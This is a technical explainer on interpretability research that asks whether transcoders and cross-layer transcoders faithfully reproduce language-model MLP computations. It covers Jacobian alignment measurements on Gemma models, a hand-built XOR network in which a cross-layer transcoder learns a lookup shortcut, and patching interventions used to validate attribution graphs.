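Weights are an awkward basis for comparing mechanisms, because networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change the network's output. These changes also leave the Jacobian the same. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active neuron, the product of that neuron's output and input weights. The Jacobian's variation across data points also reflects which neurons are active together.

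Olah therefore proposes adding a penalty to the transcoder's training loss:

$$\lVert J_{MLP} - J_{TC} \rVert_F^2$$

Computing this directly is too expensive. Gemma 3 4B has a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, so one MLP's Jacobian at one token has about 6.6 million entries, and ordinary backpropagation would need 2,560 passes to find them. A random vector reduces this to one pass per network. Write $D$ for the difference between the Jacobians, and let the components of $v$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

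$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Dv \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\big[v^\top D^\top D\, v\big] = \text{tr}\big(D^\top D\; \mathbb{E}[v v^\top]\big) = \text{tr}\big(D^\top D\big) = \lVert D \rVert_F^2$$

because $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ is the identity matrix. The vector $Dv$ is the difference between the two networks' responses to the same small nudge in direction $v$. A single random nudge gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over many training steps. A backward pass yields $v^\top D$ instead of $Dv$, which works equally well because $D$ and its transpose have the same Frobenius norm.

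The formula holds in the toy example. With $\gamma = 1$, the difference has zeros on its diagonal and −1 in the other six entries, so its squared norm is 6. If each component of $v$ is 1 or −1, $v$ can be any of eight vectors. The two with all signs equal give $\lVert Dv \rVert^2 = 12$, the other six give 4, and the average is $(2 \times 12 + 6 \times 4)/8 = 6$.

In Olah's experiment, the penalty removed the memorizing feature. The features for the three repeated coordinates remained slightly rotated.

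A transcoder can satisfy the penalty without changing its mechanism, a problem called gradient masking in research on adversarial attacks. It does this with features that have large weights and very negative biases, so they have a steep slope but barely fire. Suppose the memorizing feature stays and three more features supply the difference between the identity and the all-ones matrix, each with an activation of only 0.01 at $p$. The total Jacobian at $p$ is then exactly right, although the memorizing feature still produces nearly all of the output. The extra features barely increase a penalty on total activation. Olah found that the tanh penalty helps considerably, since it is closer to a count of active features, and suggests also penalizing each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

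Superposition sets a second limit. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, activating that feature makes the layer sensitive to the other things too. Olah expects the Jacobian to then have one large singular value and nine small ones, where singular values measure how strongly a matrix responds along each of its main directions. The nine small ones are side effects of sharing neurons, which a good transcoder should leave out. If each were a fifth as large as the main one, a transcoder that captured only the real feature would have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.04}$, or about 0.86. Nobody knows how large these side effects are in real models, so the right score is unknown.

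If two networks have the same Jacobian on every input, they compute the same function up to a constant, but they may divide the work among their parts differently. For example, the absolute value of $x$ can be computed with two neurons, as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, or with one neuron and a direct connection, as $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$. Both versions have the same outputs and slopes everywhere.

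Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims. The note shows that unfaithful features can form for an understandable reason. How often they form in transcoders for language models is an empirical question.

### Measuring alignment in real models

The Frobenius cosine, averaged over data points, is the measure of Jacobian agreement used by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, an Anthropic update from 2025. For a transcoder, the Jacobian is simple to write down. Each active feature $f$ contributes the product of its decoder vector $d_f$ and its encoder vector $e_f$, and inactive features contribute nothing:

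$$J_{TC}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^\top$$

This formula limits the rank of the surrogate's Jacobian to at most $L0$, the number of features active at the token. The surrogate therefore responds to small changes along at most $L0$ independent directions, while the MLP it imitates may have thousands of neurons responding at once.

Lindsey and colleagues tried to relax the limit by replacing transcoder features with sparsely active linear transforms, each of which applies a whole matrix to the stream. The matrices in their Haiku experiments had ranks from 32 to 512, so a few active transforms could respond along hundreds of directions. On the 18-layer model used for *Circuit Tracing*, the transforms had substantially higher Jacobian agreement than transcoders with the same number of active units. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) describes a related architecture,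 Mixture of Decoders, in which each sparsely active part has a full-rank matrix.

More worryingly, larger transcoders in the same experiment appeared to agree less with the MLP's Jacobian, even though larger dictionaries improved both reconstruction error and output match in the same model. The result is preliminary, but it fits the toy model, where the memorizing feature makes the surrogate sparser without reducing its accuracy at $p$. A larger dictionary has more room for such features.

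### Neuron features

Shabalin and Piotrowski asked which features are responsible for the agreement that does exist. Their starting point was that many transcoder features look like copies of single neurons. The models they studied have gated MLPs, in which each neuron takes two readings of the stream, $g_i$ and $u_i$, using two weight vectors $w_{gate,i}$ and $w_{up,i}$. Its activation is $\sigma(g_i)\,u_i$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. The MLP's Jacobian then has one term per neuron:

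$$J_{MLP}(x) = \sum_i w_{down,i}\, \big(u_i\, \sigma'(g_i)\, w_{gate,i} + \sigma(g_i)\, w_{up,i}\big)^\top$$

Here $w_{down,i}$ is the vector the neuron writes, and the bracket is the direction it responds to. When a neuron is strongly active, $\sigma(g_i)$ is close to $g_i$ and its slope is close to 1, so the bracket becomes $u_i\, w_{gate,i} + g_i\, w_{up,i}$. If $u_i$ and $g_i$ have similar magnitudes, each neuron therefore has two effective encoder directions, $w_{up,i} + w_{gate,i}$ when $u_i$ is positive and $w_{up,i} - w_{gate,i}$ when it is negative.

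A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder matches one of these directions and whose decoder matches the same neuron's output vector. Both matches require a cosine above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. These features form a distinct cluster in most of the 13 open transcoders examined. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, for example, some features fire at particular distances from the start of a line of text, and seven of the eight clearest ones rise and fall with a single neuron's activation.

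Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but fire more than ten times as often as other features on average. These figures are for transcoders with 262,000 features, two thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model:

| Model | Share of the dictionary | Share of feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Early layers generally have far fewer neuron features than late layers. In attribution graphs, neuron features make up at least 40 percent of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, where the share is about 38 percent. In the first third, the share is at most 33 percent.

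### The result on Gemma 3 4B

To measure agreement, Shabalin and Piotrowski ran 64 passages of 128 tokens through Gemma 3 4B, computed the MLP's Jacobian at each token after the first three, and compared it with the transcoder's. They then repeated the comparison with only some of the transcoder's features in the sum:

| Features included | Alignment with the MLP |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
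| All others | about 0.05 |

At an alignment of 0.3, the transcoder accounts for about 9 percent of the squared entries in the MLP's Jacobian, even with the best possible rescaling. For the features that don't copy neurons, the share is 0.25 percent. Across all six Gemma transcoders tested, these features reach an alignment of around 0.1, apart from an unexplained rise in the last few layers.

The rank limit makes 0.3 look less dismal. The best matrix of rank $L0$ keeps the largest $L0$ singular values $\sigma_i$ of the MLP's Jacobian and drops the others, and its alignment is

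$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le L0} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

If the MLP responded equally strongly in all 2,560 directions, a transcoder with 47 active features could reach at most $\sqrt{47/2560}$, or 0.14. If 47 directions accounted for half the squared response, the maximum would be 0.71. No transcoder of this kind can reach 1 unless the MLP responds in only a few directions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also computed the alignment of the MLP's own most active neurons, keeping as many neurons at each token as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, the neurons' alignment was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders' and most of the way to the ceiling. The neurons have an advantage because every term they contribute is a term of the true Jacobian. Still, the comparison shows that a surrogate with the same number of active units can follow the layer's responses more closely than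 these transcoders do.

The low score for the other features shows that they explain very little of the layer's response, but not that each of them is wrong. Shabalin and Piotrowski reason that any feature that models real structure in the MLP should add something to the Jacobian. The amount depends on how strongly the MLP responds in that feature's direction. At this depth, about 17 of the 47 active features are not neuron features. If all 17 were exactly right about 17 typical directions, their combined alignment would be about $\sqrt{17/2560}$, or 0.08, not far above the measured 0.05. By the same estimate, 30 neuron features in typical directions would reach only 0.11, so their measured 0.3 means that they capture directions in which the MLP responds unusually strongly.

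One case study suggests that some non-neuron features are useful. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons at layer 22 are active. Some transcoder features combine two to four neurons into a unit that responds specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such combinations. Other evidence, including the tendency of non-neuron features to differ between training runs, counts against most of them.

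The boundary between the two groups also depends partly on how training begins. In one training setup, features that don't match neurons keep much of their random starting direction, with a median cosine of 0.48 between the encoder before and after training. Starting the encoders at neuron directions instead raised the share of features with an encoder cosine above 0.5 to some neuron from 11 to 92 percent. A feature's resemblance to a neuron can therefore be left over from its initialization.

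### What the measurement leaves out

The alignment figures describe first-order agreement, which covers only infinitely small changes. In the JumpReLU transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured, even a small finite change can have a different effect from the one the Jacobian predicts. If a feature has a threshold of 2 and an activation of 2.01, lowering its input by 0.02 switches it off. Its activation then falls by 2.01, whereas the Jacobian predicts a fall of 0.02.

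The measurements also cover only per-layer transcoders, and extending them to CLTs isn't straightforward. The part of a layer's output that a CLT reconstructs from earlier layers' features doesn't respond to a change made just before that layer, although the real MLP would. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at weights instead in two open CLTs and found that the more features write to later layers, the less they resemble neurons, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, no single neuron writes to several layers, so even a faithful cross-layer feature should lose some resemblance.

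Small changes also arise without deliberate intervention, from the errors that accumulate in a full replacement model. To first order, a distortion $\delta$ shifts a transcoder's output by $J_{TC}\,\delta$, where it would shift the MLP's by $J_{MLP}\,\delta$. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) scores transcoders in three ways: with each layer reading the original stream, with each layer reading the stream with accumulated errors, and with only one layer replaced at a time. Surrogates that copied every MLP exactly would score about the same in all three. A gap between the scores depends on both the size of the errors and the response to them, so it is a less direct test than comparing Jacobians, but it uses the distortions that actually occur.

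### Keeping the original MLP

Another option is to leave the MLP in place and make its Jacobian easier to read. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. Between them, the real MLP turns input features into output features. The training loss penalizes the absolute values of the derivatives that connect the two sets, so that each output feature comes to depend on few input features:

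$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}} \right|$$

Here $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the activations of the input and output features, and $k$ is the number of features active in each SAE at a token. With 32,000 features on each side, the full table of derivatives would have about a billion entries per token. But only pairs of active features matter, and with $k = 32$ there are 1,024 of them. Training the pair of SAEs takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

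On Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large derivatives and made reconstruction only slightly worse. The derivatives were also sparser in the trained model than in a copy with random weights, which suggests that the sparsity reflects something the model learned.

The method has no transcoder, so it avoids the mismatch between transcoder and MLP. But its SAEs can misdescribe the activations, and its connections are local slopes of a function that can be nonlinear. To check how much the nonlinearity matters, Farnik and colleagues lowered single input features by 1, a large change given their median activation of 2.5. For 97.7 percent of the pairs of input and output features, the size of the change in the output feature closely matched the prediction from the slope. Some of this agreement probably comes from pairs that hardly interact, since the training penalty pushes most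 slopes towards zero. But most of the connections they examined were also nearly linear, and many of the others were linear above a threshold.

If MLPs in other models behave like this, a Jacobian measured at one point also gives some information about the effects of larger changes, and a transcoder with the wrong slope will usually mispredict the effects of those changes. The evidence so far comes from changing one feature at a time in single layers of small Pythia models, which lack the gated MLPs that most recent language models use.

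## Can a graph reproduce the answer but skip the steps?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can produce the right output but omit intermediate steps of the model's computation from the graph, because its features write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) demonstrates this in a small purpose-built network and argues that the usual training objective encourages it.

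### Path length

Ameisen and colleagues measure how long the paths in a graph are with the same normalized edges $A$ that they use for influence. Since $A^k$ covers all paths with $k$ steps, the influence that reaches an output $Y$ from the embeddings $e$ in at most $\ell$ steps is

$$P_\ell = \sum_{e} \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(A^k\right)_{Y,e}$$

Dividing by the total for all lengths gives the fraction of this influence that arrives within $\ell$ steps. In the five-node example, the path from $E$ through $A$ to $Y$ has two steps and a strength of 0.25, and the path that also passes through $B$ has three steps and a strength of 0.375. The average length, weighted by strength, is $(2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.375)/0.625$, or 2.6 steps.

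On the capital-cities prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path length was 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. The true gap may be wider, because the average covers only paths that start at an embedding, and long paths are more likely to trace back to an error node instead.

### Amplification and real steps

A graph can shorten a path without harm if the steps it leaves out only repeated each other. Suppose a signal of strength 1 lies along some direction in the residual stream, and each of two layers adds half of what it reads there. The first layer raises the signal to 1.5 and the second to 2.25. If an experimenter hides the first layer's addition from the second layer, the second adds 0.5 instead of 0.75, and the signal still reaches 2. Lange and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition, in which several layers work like one large MLP. One CLT feature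 that writes 0.5 at the first layer and 0.75 at the second is a reasonable summary of the two layers.

In a multi-step computation, the first layer writes something new and the second layer transforms it, so hiding the first layer's output removes the input the second layer needs. Nearly perpendicular write directions in the two layers are another sign of a real step, because a layer that only amplifies a signal writes along the direction it reads.

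The Copenhagen prompt seems to involve both. The seven-step chain of Copenhagen features in its per-layer graph looks like amplification. But Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and from there Copenhagen and Denmark features keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues consider the omission unfaithful to the extent that the loop also exists in the original model. The per-layer graph alone isn't enough to establish that it does.

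In the August 2025 joint review of circuit tracing, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list as an open question how much of the CLT's advantage comes from summarizing genuine amplification. One hypothesis is that MLPs are partly linear, so a feature's output passes through later layers in a predictable way that cross-layer decoders capture. If so, per-layer transcoders with a skip connection should do about as well as CLTs in attribution graphs, but they didn't in the researchers' GPT-2 tests.

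### A network with two known steps

To find out whether a CLT can skip a real step, Lange and colleagues set the weights of a network by hand, so that they knew its mechanism exactly. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers, residual connections and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

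The second layer has one neuron, which reads those four:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$, so $i$ is 1 only if both pairs differ. For example, the input (1, −1, −1, 1) gives $e = 1$, $h = 1$ and $i = 1$. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so superposition does not complicate the result.

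The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer and several strengths of sparsity penalty. When the penalty was strong enough, the CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly but never activated a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features produced the second layer's output through their second decoders.

In the run analyzed in detail, eight features were alive. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and canceled the corresponding intermediate values. The CLT had learned a lookup table, so a graph built from it would show one step from the inputs to $i$, although the network computes $i$ from $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

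An experimenter can distinguish the two accounts by setting $e$ and $h$ to zero just before the second layer reads them. In the real network, $i$ then falls from 1 to 0, but the CLT's version of $i$ stays at 1 because the CLT computes it directly from the inputs.

Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed the network perfectly, but they kept both steps. Their second-layer encoders had nonzero weights only for $e$ to $h$. A per-layer transcoder can in principle skip a step too, since the original inputs are still in the residual stream at the second layer. Skipping would have had little benefit here because one feature that reads $e$ to $h$ covers all four true cases, whereas features that read $a$ to $d$ directly would have to detect each case separately.

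### Why training rewards the shortcut

The CLT's loss depends on reconstruction and sparsity, and neither rewards following the network's steps. A CLT resembles a very wide, shallow network, because a feature at the first layer can write to every later layer. Such networks can approximate deep computations, so in principle there is usually a solution that reproduces the network's output in one step.

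Shallow solutions tend to need many more features, but they can still be sparser than the original network because the sparsity penalty depends on how many features are active, not how many exist. In the Boolean task, the original network uses five neurons, with an average of 1.25 active at a time over the 16 inputs. A full lookup table needs 12 features, one for each input on which any neuron fires. One feature is active on each of those 12 inputs and none on the other four, which averages 0.75.

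The CLT in the detailed analysis had about two active features on average, so it hadn't found this sparsest table. One likely reason is that the researchers standardized the activations. Subtracting the mean turns an inactive neuron's zero into a negative number, which active features may have to produce.

Lange and colleagues also point to the cost of extra decoders. The tanh penalty uses the length of a feature's joined decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features have a total length of $N$. The tanh then flattens the cost further. The table gives the penalty for writing to two layers, leaving out the factor $\lambda$, when each decoder vector on its own would put 0.1 (weak activation) or 3 (strong activation) into the tanh:

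| Arrangement | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to one layer | 0.100 | 0.995 |
| One feature writing to two layers | 0.140 | 1.000 |
| The same, with the two lengths added | 0.197 | 1.000 |
| Two features writing to one layer each | 0.199 | 1.990 |

For a strongly active feature, the second decoder costs almost nothing, and activating another feature at a later layer doubles the penalty.

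The third row shows the repair that Lange and colleagues considered most promising, adding up the lengths of a feature's decoders instead of joining the vectors. Hansen, who trained CLTs for Qwen 3 models, tried this informally and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. He also found the coefficient inside the tanh harder to set, because the decoder lengths varied more. The table suggests that the repair did so little because it removes the reduced penalty only for weak activations. For strong ones, the tanh has already leveled off, so adding the lengths inside it changes nothing. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder separately would give a penalty of about 2 in the strong case, but it would also penalize genuine amplification.

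The size of the lookup table also limits the shortcut. With ten XORs instead of two, the two-step network would need 21 neurons, while the full lookup table would need more than a million features. No dictionary has room for many tables of that size, so the shortcut is most plausible when a few input combinations account for most cases, as in text the model has seen many times. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible for richer computations, which would force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps.

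### Evidence from language models

If CLTs take shortcuts in language models, their early layers should have unusually many active features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using 100 million tokens of web text. Both had 10,000 features per layer, with an average of 12 to 15 active. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer, even though the researchers trained them jointly, like the CLT, on a loss summed over all layers. The imbalance therefore comes from the cross-layer decoders rather than the activations.

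Their second test used existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and a mixture of memorized passages, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences. For each graph, they added up the positive edge weights from features in layers 0 to $n$ and divided by the total:

$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{l=0}^{n} \sum_{j \in E_l} w_j}{\sum_{l} \sum_{j \in E_l} w_j}$$

Here $E_l$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $l$, and $w_j$ is the weight of edge $j$. With per-layer transcoders, this fraction grew roughly linearly from the first layer to the last. With the CLT, nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1.

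Both results would be expected whether CLTs skip steps or work as intended. A CLT that represents an amplified signal once, at the layer where it first appears, will have more active features in early layers. The edges from such a feature will also be larger, because each edge sums the effects of everything the feature writes at later layers. Lange and colleagues concede that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to one that bypasses the layers between.

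Their case study addresses this ambiguity by examining a particular step. The MIT License, a software license copied across many repositories, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100 percent probability. In the per-layer graph, two groups of features at the word "or" lead to this prediction. One promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes present-tense verbs. Some connections also run directly from license-specific words to the "sell" group, and these may be the memorized part.

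The CLT graph has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and another that fires at the commas in the list. Both depend mainly on features in layers 0 and 1 that represent individual tokens or fire almost everywhere. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. A reader of the CLT graph would conclude that the model recites the license from memory, while the per-layer graph suggests that it applies ordinary grammar and adds a small memorized correction.

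The present-tense features aren't specific to the license. They fired at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Pushing the features in the negative direction changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". On an invented license, the same intervention shifted the prediction from present-tense verbs to forms ending in "-ing". These results make it hard to justify merging the features into a detector for the MIT License, as the CLT may have done. But the features didn't activate on the other nine lists, so they don't track such lists reliably.

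Lange and colleagues call the evidence from language models preliminary, and indirect because nobody knows the model's true mechanism. They accept that Gemma may really use a shallow lookup here, in which case the CLT would be right and the intermediate structure in the per-layer transcoders would be an artifact. Lange also mentions that CLTs fail on memorized sequences, and that the team can't yet explain why. This doesn't fit the shortcut theory well, because memorized sequences ought to be the easiest to store in a lookup table.

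GPT-2 small's "greater than" behavior is a better reference point because researchers know part of its mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model predicts a later year. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that suppress earlier years and promote later ones across a wide range of starting years. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, some CLT features were much narrower. One contributed only when the last two digits of the starting year were 11, and another only when they were between 06 and 14. These features looked more like special-case lookups than the known neurons did. But Goodfire selected its features using only the 1711 prompt, and thinks that combining several prompts might have given a cleaner circuit. The narrow features show that the CLT divided the work into smaller cases, but not that it skipped a layer.

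### Does a skipped step matter?

A single MLP layer could compute the same function as the network in the Boolean experiment, so one could argue that a one-step account is legitimate. Lange replies that the network they built has two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, however good the reconstruction is. The intervention on $e$ and $h$ supports him, because a one-step account is valid for the function but makes a false prediction about this network.

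A different reply is that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions about the model's behavior on new inputs. We can check for such errors by giving the Boolean network numbers other than 1 and −1. A lookup table with one detector for each true combination, such as $\text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$ for (1, −1, −1, 1), agrees with the network on all 16 training inputs. But on the input (2, −1, 0, 0), all four detectors output 0, so the table gives $i = 0$. In the real network $e$ is 2, so $i$ is 1.

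Lange would expect a faithful surrogate to pass such tests, but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, two programs can give the same correct product for every pair of numbers, even though one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. This difference in method doesn't matter to someone who only wants to forecast outputs, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it, or who plans to edit an intermediate step.

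Skipped steps matter even to skeptics of the stronger requirement, because interventions give the later layers new inputs. If a table was built without any cases that combine $e = 0$ with inputs that should make $e = 1$, there is no reason to expect its output for that combination to be correct.

### Comparing per-layer and cross-layer graphs

Running both kinds of transcoder on the same prompt takes little effort and can help find steps that a CLT may have skipped. For example, Lindsey and colleagues report a Gemma 2 2B graph for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" with a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. If a CLT graph had only the direct paths, that would be a reason to look for the missing Texas features.

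The comparison can't determine which graph is right. A per-layer graph isn't ground truth. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that its features match the MLP's derivatives only weakly, and Olah's absolute-value example shows that they can misrepresent even a single layer. Per-layer transcoders can also make one operation look like several steps, because they must represent a signal again at every layer that amplifies it. A lower replacement score for the per-layer graph doesn't prove that the CLT graph is right, since skipping steps can raise that score.

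Agreement between the two surrogates is more informative when both graphs show an intermediate step than when both omit it. The CLT's training favors dropping intermediate steps, so a step that still appears in its graph is less likely to be an artifact of depth. That training could also explain why a step is missing, so its absence is weak evidence about whether the model performs it. The two surrogates don't provide independent evidence, though, because both learn from the same activations under similar sparsity penalties.

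When the graphs disagree, researchers have to run the deciding experiment in the original model. For the MIT License, they could let the early layers write their usual output but remove the present-tense signal before the later layers read it. Ordinary steering wouldn't be enough, because it removes a feature's direction everywhere and would also weaken a signal that several layers merely amplify. The handoff is easy to isolate in the Boolean network, where each value has its own direction, but harder in a language model, where features overlap and removing one usually disturbs others.

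## Do interventions on the model confirm the graph?

Experiments on the original model confirm attribution graphs fairly well in coarse terms and over short distances. Suppressing a group of features usually weakens the features and outputs downstream of it in the graph. The agreement is much worse many layers later, and the size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. Some confirmations are also weak evidence, because the way researchers compute edges makes the result almost certain in advance.

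### Changing a feature in the original model

To inhibit or boost a feature, the experimenter multiplies its activation by a factor $M$ and changes the outputs of the MLPs to match. For a feature $s$ with activation $a_s$, the new output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$$

where $y^{\ell}$ is the true output on the unchanged prompt. A factor of 0 removes the feature, a factor of −1 reverses what it writes, and a factor above 1 boosts it. The later layers then run with the model's own MLPs. To find out how a later feature responded, the experimenter passes the changed residual stream through that feature's encoder.

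A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and the obvious way to remove it is to subtract its decoder vector at each layer as the model runs. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can count the feature's effect twice. In the earlier example of two layers that each add half of what they read, one cross-layer feature raises a signal from 1 to 2.25 by writing 0.5 and then 0.75. Removing the feature should bring the signal back to 1. But after 0.5 is subtracted at the first layer, the second layer reads a weaker signal and writes only 0.5, so subtracting the full 0.75 there leaves the signal at 0.75. The error grows with the number of layers, and with five such layers the signal ends at about −5.1 instead of 1.

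Constrained patching avoids the problem. The experimenter chooses a range of layers, uses recordings from the unchanged run to calculate the changed MLP outputs throughout that range, and clamps the MLPs to those values. In the example, both layers then write 0 and the signal stays at 1. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs run normally and can respond to the change.

However, nothing inside the range can respond to the intervention. If the feature is in layer 1 and the range runs to layer 5, the intervention changes what a feature in layer 3 reads, but the MLPs at layers 4 and 5 can't respond because their outputs are already fixed. An experiment whose range covered every layer would not test the model's response at all, while one whose range stops early leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers.

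This trade-off can be tested in the acronym example, where the features for "Analytics" promote "DAG" mainly through other features at layer 13 and beyond. As the experimenter extends the range of clamped layers, the effect on the output should level off before layer 13, then shrink as the range includes more of the features that carry the effect.

Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond. The experimenter recomputes each feature that reads from a changed layer, decodes its new activation, and passes the resulting residual stream back to the model at the end of the range. This includes knock-on effects within the range, but the transcoder computes them rather than the model's MLPs, so the experiment partly relies on the surrogate it is meant to check. Errors can also build up through repeated encoding and decoding. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained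 patching for validating graphs. The circuit-tracer library of Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default, with constrained patching as an option, so two papers that report the same kind of intervention may have run different experiments.

### Which predictions can fail

Consider a graph in which feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes an output token. An experimenter who inhibits A will almost certainly see B weaken. The intervention changes the stream along A's decoder vector, attention carries the change to B along fixed paths, and B's encoder reads it. The edge from A to B comes from the same calculation. If the clamped range extends to the layer that B reads, the change in B's input is

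$$\Delta h_B = (M-1)\,A_{A \to B}$$

apart from any change in normalization. If the range ends earlier, the MLPs in between can respond and alter the result somewhat. Ameisen and colleagues accordingly describe direct edges as "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen.

The response of C is a real test, because it depends on the MLP that B stands in for. Suppose B's input is 8, of which A supplies 6, and C's input is 5, of which B supplies 4. Both features have a threshold of 0, and A has no direct edge to C. Removing A cuts B to a quarter of its activation, so the edge from B to C should fall from 4 to 1. The original model may behave differently:

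| | Before | Prediction from the graph | Model, if B is a real step | Model, if B is an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's input | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C's input | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

In the last column, something other than A causes the MLP to write the vector that C reads. The transcoder reproduces the MLP's output on this prompt but attributes it to the wrong input. B still weakens as expected, because its response depends on its encoder and the changed stream, not on the MLP's output.

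Testing the edges one at a time would miss this error. If the experimenter removes B directly, C's input falls from 5 to 1 whether or not B is a real step, because the intervention itself removes B's decoder vector from the stream. The tests on single edges can therefore all succeed without confirming the whole chain. To test B, the experimenter has to intervene on A, end the clamped range before the MLP at B's layer, and measure C or the output.

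These experiments also keep the attention patterns fixed at their values on the unchanged prompt. This makes them a fair test of a graph that treats attention as fixed, but the same intervention could have a different effect if the attention patterns were allowed to change.

### Case studies

Ameisen and colleagues reversed one group of features at a time in the acronym graph. Suppressing the features for each word weakened the features for its initial, which was almost guaranteed. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the group that promotes "DA" as the start of the acronym. This second result is stronger evidence to the extent that the effect passes through the features for the separate letters.

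The graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" has two parallel paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts at the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group strongly affected the model's preference for "basketball" but had comparatively little effect on the other group. That small effect matters because an intervention that merely damaged the model would probably have weakened both groups.

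For the sum 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the features further along the last-digit path weakened, the ones for approximate size mostly didn't, and the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. However, when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The interventions supported the separation between the two kinds of path, but the graph wasn't precise enough to predict which wrong digit the model would give.

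Hanna and colleagues tried to replace one intermediate step with another on the earlier Gemma 2 2B prompt whose graph runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and inserted California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, at ten times their original strength. The model's top prediction changed from "Austin" (44 percent probability) to "Sacramento" (30 percent), and the probability of "Austin" fell to 9 percent.

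This result is more convincing than a drop in the probability of "Austin" would have been, because a large disturbance could lower that probability in many ways but would rarely favor the capital of the inserted state. It shows that later layers can use a representation of the state to choose a capital. Because the factors are large, it is weaker evidence about how much the model relies on the Texas features at their normal strength.

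### How well influence predicts effects

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs systematically on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in turn and used KL divergence to measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities. A feature's influence on the output, summed over all paths, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and its activation was the worst predictor. Since influence includes longer paths and direct edges do not, its better predictions are evidence that those paths contain real information about the model.

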